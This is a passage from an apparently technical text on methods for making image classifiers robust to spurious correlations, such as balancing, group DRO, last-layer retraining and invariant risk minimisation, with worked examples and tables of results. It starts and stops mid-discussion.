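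Makar and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a penalty when the network's features have different distributions on the two backgrounds. They calculate this penalty on the weighted data. On the raw data, where cows are more common on grass, it would also discourage features that respond to a cow's shape.

They prove that the best classifier for the weighted distribution uses only core features, and that its risk stays the same if the association between background and label changes. The proof assumes that background and label do not cause each other, that class frequencies stay fixed, and that every combination of background and label occurs. The last condition, called overlap, is easy to check by counting the images in each combination. Reweighting cannot make up for a combination that has no images, such as cows on sand.

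### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing against one nuisance feature may leave others informative. Suppose the country also affects the light, which is bright in 90% of A's pictures and 10% of B's, and that light and landscape are independent within each country. Before weighting, 82% of the animals in bright light are cows. After weighting to balance animals against backgrounds, about 70% still are, so a classifier can still use the light as a shortcut.

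If each picture's country is recorded, we can balance animals against countries instead. Within a country, neither grass nor light depends on the animal, so this balancing makes both useless for telling the animals apart. It also reduces the effective sample size more, from 1,000 pictures to 360, because camels in A and cows in B each make up only 5% of the pictures.

*Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (2023) describes backdoor adjustment as reweighting data to fit a graph without the confounding arrow. But Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing a label against a nuisance feature does not always have this effect. They tested several causal structures by adding coloured noise to handwritten digits. When the label and a confounded colour caused the image, balancing raised worst-group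 accuracy from 38% to 84%. With an additional confounded feature, a green cross in one corner, worst-group accuracy after balancing was only 56%.

Balancing failed when the colour depended on both the label and the nuisance variable, as an animal's fur can depend on both species and habitat. Even in the balanced data, one colour occurred with only one label, so the network could still use colour to predict the label. When this was no longer true of the test pictures, the network got every picture in its worst group wrong.

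When features cause the label, weights that depend on the label can create a new association between core and nuisance features. This can happen because the label is then a common effect of the core features and whatever confounds the label with the nuisance feature. In an experiment on product reviews, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but overall accuracy was only 58%.

These failures can be hard to diagnose in real data. On CelebA, Schrouff and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67% by balancing hair colour against gender, and to 73% by also pretraining the network. This was still below the average accuracy of 87%. They suspected another confounder, because forcing the features to carry no information about gender within each hair colour lowered worst-group accuracy to 15%.

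### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group does worst:

minimise over f: max_g E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g]

In the cow-and-camel data, the background rule is right for two groups and wrong for the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape detector scores 75% in all four groups, so group DRO selects it. A classifier's accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is at least its worst-group accuracy. This guarantee covers swapped backgrounds and a change in the share of cows, but not a background that none of the groups contains.

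Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group. At each step, they take a training example, increase its group's weight according to the example's loss, rescale all the weights to sum to one, and scale the network's update by that group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore come to have the most influence on training.

This fails if the network can memorise every training picture, because the training loss is then near zero in all groups, leaving almost nothing to reduce in the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

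| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Preventing memorisation made ERM worse. When a network cannot fit every training example, ERM leaves errors in the rare group because they add little to the average loss.

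Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. Combined with the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

With thorough tuning, ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, equal group weights 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. Reweighting therefore achieves most of group DRO's gain over ERM when something prevents memorisation. These gains depend on having examples from the rare groups. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set contained no birds on unusual backgrounds.

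The choice of pictures within each group matters too. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of choosing a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, which rose to 63.7% with a better mix of groups. With that mix, choosing easy pictures gave 64.0%, while choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image network combines its features into a score for each class. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether networks that use the background fail to learn the object's features, or learn them but give them too little weight.

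They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on the birds alone, against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds could recognise birds almost as well as one trained on birds with the background removed. It made mistakes when a misleading background outweighed what it had learned about the bird.

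Deep feature reweighting trains a network with ERM, then freezes all but the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Using part of the validation data as this set raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The method performs about as well as group DRO and takes much less compute. Retraining the last layer on the original training images worked less well than using new ones.

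The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit above a more complex object, similar to those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every picture where the two disagreed. A new last layer could still recover the lower object if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck, which are harder to learn. Simplicity bias can therefore control a network's answers without erasing the more complex feature, but the network can fail to learn that feature well if it is much harder than the simple one.

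Retraining the last layer also has limits on larger tasks. When an image's shape and texture indicated different classes, an ImageNet network followed the shape 21% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on them gave 81%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky found that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and improved worst-group accuracy by training the new classifier on features from every layer (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024).

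### Using a classifier's predictions to find the background

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by how much group labelling they need. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training images, while last-layer retraining needs them only for a validation set. Some methods use none, including Feature Matching Intervention (FMI), from Li and Xie's 2025 paper of the same name.

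FMI assumes that a network trained with ERM has learned the shortcut, so it uses that network's predictions as a proxy for the background. It groups the images by predicted label and draws a subsample in which both true labels are equally common within each group. It then trains a second network on the subsample. Li and Xie describe this as emulating a perfect intervention on the spurious feature.

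The method works as intended on the cow-and-camel pictures. The most accurate rule for them uses only the background, so the ERM network predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Matching then keeps 360 of the 1,000 pictures, with equal numbers of cows and camels on each background, so the second network has to use shape.

If the assumption is false, FMI can remove the core feature and keep the shortcut. Suppose the shape detector is right 90% of the time. The first network, trained by ERM, then predicts from the shape when the clues disagree. Matching on its predictions makes the shape useless but leaves grass as an 82% reliable clue, so the second network learns the background. After the countries swap backgrounds, the second network gets only 18% right, whereas the first would have got 90%.

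Li and Xie's results on coloured digits fit this prediction. They trained on two of the dataset's three environments at a time and tested on the third.

| Colour matches label in training, on average | In the test environment | ERM | FMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 10.0% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 53.3% | 47.5% |
| 45% | 90% | 49.9% | 27.0% |

FMI helped greatly where colour was a strong clue in training. Li and Xie accept that their assumption fails in the other cases, and suggest that FMI does worse there because it discards pictures. Having too few pictures could lower accuracy to 50%, but probably not to 27%. More likely, matching removed the digit's shape and left the colour. In the last row, colour matches the label slightly less than half the time in training, so a network would learn to predict the label that doesn't match the colour, which is wrong for most of the test pictures.

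Li and Xie propose checking the assumption with a second environment. If the relation between the ERM network's prediction and the true label differs between environments, they conclude that the network learned a spurious feature. This check has the same weakness as the calibration test of Wald and colleagues: it would wrongly identify the shape detector as spurious in a comparison of countries A and B. Li and Xie's theory rules out this error by assuming that core features cause the label with the same error rate everywhere and that there are no hidden variables.

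On Waterbirds, FMI reached 64.8%, compared with 54.8% for ERM and 68.6% for the best of the other methods. FMI's results had a standard deviation of 8 points across runs.

### Inferring the background from several environments

*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* infers a hidden nuisance variable Z by comparing environments. It assumes that the label and Z produce the picture in the same way in every environment, while the association between the label and Z varies. It estimates Z from the picture and its label using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures into a few numbers and reconstruct them.

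The next step uses the propensity score, the probability of each label given Z. For each training picture, the method finds pictures from the same environment with different labels and the closest scores. A cow on grass would be matched with a camel on grass. In a perfectly matched batch, Z no longer predicts the label. The paper proves that the best classifier for such a distribution has the lowest worst-case risk over all the environments in its model, if those environments are diverse enough.

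Recovering Z requires enough variety in the training data. With m labels, e training environments and n hidden dimensions, each described by k statistics, one condition is

m · e > n · k

If each dimension has a normal distribution, k is 2, one for the mean and one for the variance. Two labels and two environments then allow only one hidden dimension, which may be enough for the colour of a digit. Five labels and three environments allow seven, which is a small number for the scenery in real photographs. The theorem also requires the association to change in sufficiently different ways.

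On the two-class coloured digits, tested where colour matched the label 10% of the time, balanced batches raised accuracy from 10.0% to 37.6% for ERM and from 9.9% to 57.2% for CORAL, a method that makes features similarly distributed across environments. On DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, they raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 68.2% for ERM and from 67.5% to 69.7% for CORAL.

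Most of that improvement comes from the coloured digits. Over the other six datasets, the average gain was about 0.5 points for ERM and 0.1 for CORAL. On camera-trap pictures, ERM improved from 46.1% to 48.0% while CORAL fell from 47.6% to 47.0%. We can check the inferred variable against a digit's known colour, but we have no such record for photographs. If the network misses a nuisance feature, matching leaves that feature associated with the label.

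### Why images and labels are not enough

Mao and colleagues proved in 2022 that images and labels from one environment alone do not determine P(Y | do(X)) in their causal graph, where the image X affects the label Y and a hidden concept affects both.

Two imaginary worlds show why. In both, the pictures are so blurry that only grass or sand is visible, and there are equal numbers of each. The label is "cow" for 82% of the grassy pictures and 18% of the sandy ones. In one world, annotators guess from the picture, so giving them a grassy picture makes them answer "cow" with probability 0.82. In the other, a ranger who saw the animal supplies the label, so replacing the picture does not change the label, and P(cow | do(grassy picture)) is 0.5, the overall share of cows. Both worlds produce identical data, so no number of pictures could distinguish them.

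Identifying the effect therefore requires an additional assumption or variable. Backdoor adjustment would need a record of the hidden concept. Mao and colleagues instead rely on assumptions about what annotators look at and what neural networks learn.

### A theorem for the unrecorded case

They divide each picture X into causal factors Z, such as the shape of a waterbird, and spurious factors W, such as patches of blue or the texture of feathers. A network also computes a representation R, a list of numbers describing the picture. The theorem needs three assumptions:

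- Decomposition: W affects Z, and affects the label only through Z, although a hidden cause may link W and the label.
- Sufficient representation: pictures with different causal factors have different representations, so R loses no information about Z.
- Selective prediction: given the representation r of one picture and a second picture x′, a network predicts what the true labelling process would give for the causal factors of the first and the spurious factors of the second.

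The proof then has four steps.

1. Setting the picture means setting both of its parts, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(z, w)).
2. Once z is fixed, w has no remaining effect on the label, so this equals P(y | do(z)).
3. The backdoor path from Z to the label runs through W. Backdoor adjustment therefore gives P(y | do(z)) = Σ_w′ P(y | z, w′) · P(w′).
4. Nobody observes z and w′ separately, so the representation r stands in for z and the second picture x′ supplies w′:

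P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) · P(x′)

In the cow-and-camel example, z is the shape detector's output and w′ is the background. When the detector outputs "cow", the probability of a cow is 0.93 on grass and 0.40 on sand. Averaging over backgrounds gives 0.66 whatever the actual background, so the classifier follows the shape and is right 75% of the time in every environment. Its confidence of 0.66 is too low, whereas balancing the data would give 0.75.

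Step 3 also needs overlap, which is harder to satisfy here. Mao and colleagues call Z a direct function of W. If W determined Z completely, the sum would include combinations that never occur, such as the shape of a cow with all the patches of a camel, and we could not estimate their label probabilities from data. The step works if the causal factors vary somewhat independently of the spurious ones.

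In practice, the representation r comes from a pretrained network or a variational autoencoder. The predicting network receives r together with small patches of a second picture. Cutting that picture into patches destroys its overall shape, and the part of the network that processes them is kept simple, so it should pick up only colour, texture and background. At test time, the method combines the new picture's representation with 256 random training pictures and averages the predictions.

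The table separates the effect of the network's design from the effect of averaging. The representations came from two networks, SimCLR, which was trained without labels, and ResNet-50, which was trained with them.

| Test pictures | ERM | New design, one prediction | New design, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
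| ImageNet-Rendition, SimCLR | 37.8% | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet-Rendition, ResNet-50 | 25.0% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, SimCLR | 27.4% | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 22.6% |

ImageNet-Rendition contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Averaging, the part the theorem justifies, helped in every row, but on coloured digits, Waterbirds and the ResNet-50 tests, more than half the gain over ERM came from the design alone. Accuracy on familiar pictures of coloured digits also fell from 99.5% to 82.9%.

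Mao and colleagues report that their method slightly outperforms group DRO on Waterbirds without using group labels. Their figure for group DRO is 76.9%, which matches Sagawa and colleagues' result for group DRO with standard training. The tuned version of group DRO reached 91.4%. The two ImageNet tests have no separate test set, so Mao and colleagues report the best accuracy on the evaluation images, which probably makes those figures somewhat optimistic.

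One could check the decomposition assumption directly by showing annotators the same object on different backgrounds. If their labels changed, the background would affect the label other than through the object, and step 2 would fail. This check is impossible for an old dataset if nobody knows how its labels arose, because they may have come from a ranger's notes or a photograph's caption, which could contain information that the picture does not.

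Whether the representation is sufficient is easier to test, at least on data with recorded groups, by training a new last layer on balanced images, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. If the representation has lost the object's shape, averaging cannot restore it. Mao and colleagues suspect such a loss in networks trained with labels. On ImageNet-Rendition, two such networks did better, by 1.1 and 1.8 points, with a rival method that suppresses the features a classifier relies on most. But the gains over ERM were larger for networks trained with labels than for the others, the opposite of what this explanation would suggest.

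Selective prediction is the most doubtful assumption. Mao and colleagues argue that the network gains nothing by reading the background from r if it can already read it from the patches. This is true if r and the patches come from the same picture during training, as their text describes, but their algorithm takes the patches from a second picture drawn at random from the same class. The two backgrounds are then separate clues to the label, so the network can gain by using both, and averaging does not remove the effect of the one in r. Composite pictures would test this, since changing the background behind the first bird should leave the averaged prediction unchanged if the assumption holds. The published heat maps, which show the network attending to objects, are weaker evidence.

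### Front-door adjustment by style transfer

Mao and colleagues note that their formula resembles front-door adjustment, Pearl's method for a hidden confounder when a recorded variable carries the whole effect. This variable Z, the mediator, must satisfy three conditions: X affects Y only through Z, nothing confounds X and Z, and X blocks every backdoor path from Z to Y. We can then estimate the effect of X on Z directly, estimate the effect of Z on Y by adjusting for X, and combine them:

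P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) · P(x′)

In *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023) take Z to be the meaningful content of a picture, such as the form of a giraffe. If a network computes this content from the picture alone, the second and third conditions hold automatically in their graph. The first condition fails if the label depends on anything the network leaves out.

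Computing the content from the picture creates another problem, because the formula requires the label probability for the content z of one picture x combined with a different picture x′. If x shows a giraffe and x′ an elephant, the data contain no such combination, since the content computed from x′ is never a giraffe. Nguyen and colleagues supply the missing combination by redrawing x in the style of x′. One of their techniques gives the features of x the same mean and spread as those of x′. Another keeps the phase of x's Fourier transform, which mostly carries outlines, and mixes its amplitude, which carries much of the style, with that of x′.

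They then train the classifier to give the redrawn pictures the original label. This adds the assumption that style has no bearing on the label, much as the image edits of Ilse and colleagues assume that hue has none. An annotator could check a sample of redrawn pictures, but that would not show whether the original labels depended on something outside the picture.

Their classifier averages its predictions over the original picture and versions in several styles, in both training and use. Average accuracy on unseen environments rose from 79.5% with ERM to 86.8% on PACS, from 64.2% to 66.4% on pictures of office and household objects, and from 73.7% to 81.3% on digits. A comparison on PACS separates the contributions:

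| Use of redrawn pictures | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| As ordinary extra training data | 84.8% |
| Averaged predictions in training only | 84.9% |
| Averaged predictions in training and use | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement over ERM therefore comes from data augmentation. Averaging during training adds almost nothing, while averaging when classifying new pictures adds about 2 points. Those 2 points are not clear evidence for the front-door formula, because averaging over several altered versions of a picture could also make an ordinary classifier more stable.

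Nguyen and colleagues suggest that their method reverts to ERM if the mediator captures some spurious features, but it could do worse than ERM if style transfer damages the content. In their tests, accuracy rose as they transferred more of the style, then fell at full strength, where the redrawn pictures had lost some of the original object.

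## Learning from several environments

Camera-trap pictures usually come with a record of which camera took them, but rarely with one of the background. Engineers often discard the camera record by shuffling all the pictures together before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, similarly mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. The mixing also removed the evidence of which relations between picture and label hold for every writer.

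Invariance methods learn from images taken in several environments, such as those recorded by different cameras. Moving from one camera to another changes the background, light and viewing angle but not the shape of a cow, so it acts as an unplanned intervention. Because no experimenter controls which features change or by how much, the methods look for a relation between image and label that is the same in all the training environments, and assume that it will also hold in new ones.

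### Testing sets of variables for invariance

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed this idea for data with named variables, such as the activity levels of genes. Suppose that Y depends on its direct causes through a fixed equation with fixed noise. If the environments differ only in how the other variables arise, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. The user doesn't need to know which variables changed. The procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

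1. For every possible set of variables, predict Y from that set and test whether the same prediction equation, with the same spread of errors, fits every environment.
2. Reject the sets that fail the test.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

A small example shows why the last step takes an intersection. Let X₁ be a patient's exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ the amount of coughing:

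Y = X₁ + N₁, X₂ = Y + N₂

Both noise terms have variance 1. Exposure has variance 1 in one town and 4 in another.

| Variables used | Best prediction of Y, town 1 | Error variance | Best prediction of Y, town 2 | Error variance | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | No |
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | X₁ | 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 X₂ | 0.83 | No |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ | 0.5 | Yes |

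Using both variables gives the smallest errors and passes the test. But coughing is an effect of the illness, and a rule that relies on it would go wrong in a town where everyone takes cough medicine. The problem doesn't show up in these two towns because illness produces coughing in the same way in both. The intersection of the two accepted sets contains only X₁, which is the right answer. A third town where N₂ has variance 3 would change the weights in the last row to 0.75 and 0.25, and the test would then reject the set containing both variables too.

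The intersection can contain a variable that is not a direct cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes. If the test makes this mistake at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported variable is a direct cause. This guarantee holds for any number of environments, but with few of them the procedure may report no variables. With only one environment, the empty set passes the test, so the intersection is empty.

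None of this transfers easily to images. The procedure has to consider every set of variables, and a 28-by-28 image of a digit has 784 pixels, which make about 10²³⁶ sets. Pixels are also the wrong variables, since the same pixel can show a cow's back in one picture and grass in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things a camera captures, not between pixels.

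The main results also require that no hidden variable influences Y and that no environment changes Y's equation. Countries A and B violate the second assumption because cows are more common in A. A shift in the hidden confounder can also violate it.

### From sets of variables to a learned representation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the choice among named variables with a representation Φ, a function that a network learns and that turns a picture into features. A classifier w then turns those features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues require the same w to be the best possible classifier in every training environment:

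minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e, with Φ held fixed

Here Rᵉ is the risk in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ kept the background, the best w would differ between countries where different shares of cows stand on grass, so no single w could satisfy the constraint. A Φ that discards everything satisfies it but predicts badly, so minimising the sum of risks rules it out.

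For the usual losses, the constraint means that the average label, given the features, is the same in every environment. This is weaker than the condition in invariant causal prediction, which also requires the errors to have the same spread in every environment. If severity had noise of variance 10 in one town and 20 in another, invariant causal prediction would reject X₁, but IRM would accept it because the best weight on it is 1 in both towns.

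The objective requires an outer search for Φ and, for each candidate, an inner search for the best w in every environment. This takes too much computation for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. An obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, is discontinuous at the point training is supposed to reach. As Φ shrinks a nuisance feature towards zero, the best classifier gives that feature an ever larger weight to compensate, so the penalty jumps when the feature disappears.

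The slope of the risk has no such jump. If w is the best classifier in an environment, a small change to w does not reduce the risk there, so the slope is zero. It is also possible to fix w at the number 1, because Φ can absorb any rescaling and produce the prediction itself. This gives the version that people use in practice, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

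The penalty measures whether multiplying all the network's outputs by a slightly different number would lower the error in one environment. The constant λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, the dataset of coloured digits that many later methods have also used. Its construction has four steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
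2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Choose a colour, red or green, that agrees with the flipped label in 90% of pictures in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit accordingly.

The flipped labels limit shape to 75% accuracy, while colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, so a classifier trained by ERM on unlimited data would rely on colour. Training for the worse of the two environments, as group DRO does when each environment is a group, doesn't help, because colour is still right 80% of the time there.

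The penalty can distinguish between the two rules. Suppose the label, the digit's class and the colour are each coded as +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best rule that uses only the digit predicts 0.5 times its class, and a good compromise that uses only colour predicts 0.7 times the colour.

| Rule | Risk where colour is 90% reliable | Risk where it is 80% reliable | Slopes |
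|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × digit | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.7 × colour | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.07 and +0.07 |

The colour rule underestimates how often colour predicts the label in one environment and overestimates it in the other. Its total risk is 0.24 lower than the digit rule's, and its squared slopes add up to only 0.0098, so the penalised objective favours the colour rule unless λ exceeds about 24.

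Risk extrapolation, which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the variance of the risks across environments instead of their slopes. It would also favour the digit rule here, because that rule's risk is 0.375 in both environments. But requiring equal risks is stricter than requiring the average label to stay the same. When the amount of noise in the severity of the illness differs between the towns, the correct rule has unequal risks, so risk extrapolation would penalise it.

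The published accuracies on Colored MNIST were these:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about 6 points of a network trained on images without colour, although nothing in its training identified colour as the problem. But the comparison with ERM favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original experiment used test results to choose IRM's training settings, while ERM's were arbitrary. When they drew settings at random for both and used squared error, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. However, the IRM network that best met its own training objective had a higher test loss than a network that always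 outputs zero. An engineer without images from the new environment could easily have picked a bad network.

Arjovsky and colleagues did not expect IRM to help everywhere. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, one character suggests that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when people label pictures by looking at them, because the relation between picture and label is then stable. IRM helps more when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy that accompanies an X-ray.

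### How many environments, and how different

Two training environments were enough for the coloured digits because only one nuisance feature varied, but scenery has many. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses how the number of environments matters in a simple model. In this model, the label determines the average values of the core and nuisance features, with normally distributed noise around them. The relation between label and core features is the same in every environment, while the relation between label and nuisance features differs. A linear function turns the features into an observation, and another recovers the features from it.

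With unlimited pictures from each environment, IRM finds the best rule based only on core features if there are more environments than nuisance dimensions, apart from degenerate cases. If the number of environments is at most the number of nuisance dimensions, and the environments' nuisance averages are linearly independent, IRM selects a rule that also uses nuisance features, because that rule satisfies the constraint too and has a lower risk.

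To see why, suppose there are two nuisance features, greenness and brightness, each with noise of variance 1. The table gives their average values in pictures of cows, and the averages for camels are the negatives of these.

| Environment | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The relation of greenness to the label changes between the training environments, and so does that of brightness, but the relation of their sum to the label stays the same. The sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both environments, with the same noise, so the same rule for predicting the label from it is best in both. IRM would therefore keep the sum, and the classifier would make errors in the new environment as a result. Adding a third training environment where the sum had a different relation to the label would rule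 out this use of the sum.

With 100 nuisance features, IRM would need at least 101 environments. Some datasets have that many, such as iWildCam, whose training data come from 243 cameras, but nobody knows how many nuisance dimensions those cameras vary in. The bound that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for their linear model depends on the total number of observed dimensions, so it is even harder to satisfy with images.

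Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the number of environments matters less than their diversity. They measure diversity by a quantity γ, the size of the differences between environments in their nuisance features. If γ is zero, unlimited data may not be enough to identify the core features. In a linear model with normally distributed variables, where k of the d dimensions are core features, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

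k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling the differences between them cuts it to a quarter. A few very different camera sites can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

Many environments are still needed, because the formula holds under the assumption that the differences between environments cover every nuisance direction. Zhou and colleagues note that a large γ alone does not ensure this. The differences among |E| environments can span at most |E| − 1 directions, so covering all d − k nuisance directions takes more than d − k environments, the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

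Even with enough data and diverse environments, finding the core feature may take too long in practice. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate number of examples but would take exponential time. A fast algorithm for these cases would also solve a problem that they assume is hard, which involves finding a few relevant numbers hidden among many. The construction needs only two environments. If the assumption holds, invariant learning can fail even when the data contain the necessary information. These are specially built worst cases, so the result does not show that learning from photographs is this hard.

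### A classifier that is invariant only near the training data

The linear results rely on counting how many rules each new environment eliminates. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this reasoning fails for a flexible network. They describe a classifier that checks whether a picture's nuisance features resemble those of any training environment. If they do, it uses only the core features; otherwise it uses all the features, as a classifier trained with ERM would.

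On the training data, this classifier behaves almost exactly like the one we want. In one version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction, with 100 nuisance dimensions, it uses more than the core features on only about 4 training pictures in a million, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, it matches the ERM classifier on nearly every picture. If the link between nuisance features and label also reverses strongly enough, it misclassifies almost every picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that risk extrapolation and several similar methods have the same weakness.

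The theorem proves that such a classifier exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. There is no obvious reason why training would produce such an elaborate switch. Still, the theorem shows that a low penalty on the training environments cannot by itself guarantee anything about performance in a distant one. A guarantee requires a further assumption, either about the rules networks tend to learn or about how far new environments can differ from the training environments.

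### The gap between the penalty and the principle

IRM's principle covers every possible classifier on top of the features, but its practical penalty covers only multiplication by a single number. Kamath and colleagues found a case where this difference matters. They reduced the coloured digits to two clues, the digit and its colour. The digit matches the label 90% of the time, while the colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

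The table gives the outputs for a digit that indicates the label +1. For a digit that indicates −1, the signs are reversed.

| Method | Output if the colour agrees | Output if it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full principle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, slopes exactly zero | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

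The rule in the last row depends on colour even more than ERM does, yet it counts as invariant under the penalty. Where the colour is right 80% of the time, the average label is 0.95 when the clues agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The rule's output is slightly too high when the clues agree, which is the more common case, and much too low when they disagree. Multiplying all outputs by one number cannot correct both errors, and their effects on the slope cancel exactly.

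Adding more environments of this kind does not help. With squared error, the slope is zero when the average of Φ² equals the average of Φ · Y. Both averages change linearly with the reliability of the colour, so a rule that satisfies this condition at two reliabilities satisfies it at every reliability. The penalty would lead to the digit-only rule only if the colour's average reliability in training were between about 29% and 71%.

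All three rules in the table agree on the label of every picture, because the sign of the output always follows the digit. The damage is therefore to the classifier's confidence, not its accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on real coloured digits with these proportions, IRM did about as well as ERM, although the theory would suggest that it should do worse. The example is still a serious problem for IRM, because it is hardly more complicated than the one that motivated the method.

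Limited data cause another difficulty. With colour reliabilities of exactly 90%, 80% and 70% and a digit that is always 75% reliable, setting the slopes to zero gives the digit rule. Kamath and colleagues shifted these figures by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. After that, only outputting zero for every picture made all the slopes exactly zero. So λ must be large enough to overcome the shortcut but not so large that the network stops predicting, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

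Even the full IRM principle can select the wrong rule. Kamath and colleagues describe environments with two clues that each have a stable relation to the label, but no rule combining them is invariant. The first clue gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second gives a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on how often it is informative. If the second clue is often informative in the training environments, IRM selects it and does worse elsewhere.

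### Which independence to require

IRM and risk extrapolation both target the condition Y ⊥ E | φ(X). Other methods target φ(X) ⊥ E or φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. Of these three conditions, the shape detector satisfied only φ(X) ⊥ E | Y across countries A and B.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that the right condition to impose on the core features depends on the causal graph. In their main graph, the core features X_c cause the label, and A is a recorded nuisance feature. The right condition then depends on how A became associated with the label.

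| Source of the association | Path between core features and A | Condition that holds |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects A | X_c → Y → A | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
| A hidden common cause C | X_c → Y ← C → A | X_c ⊥ A without conditioning on Y |
| Selection of pictures by label and A | X_c → Y → selection ← A | X_c ⊥ A given Y |
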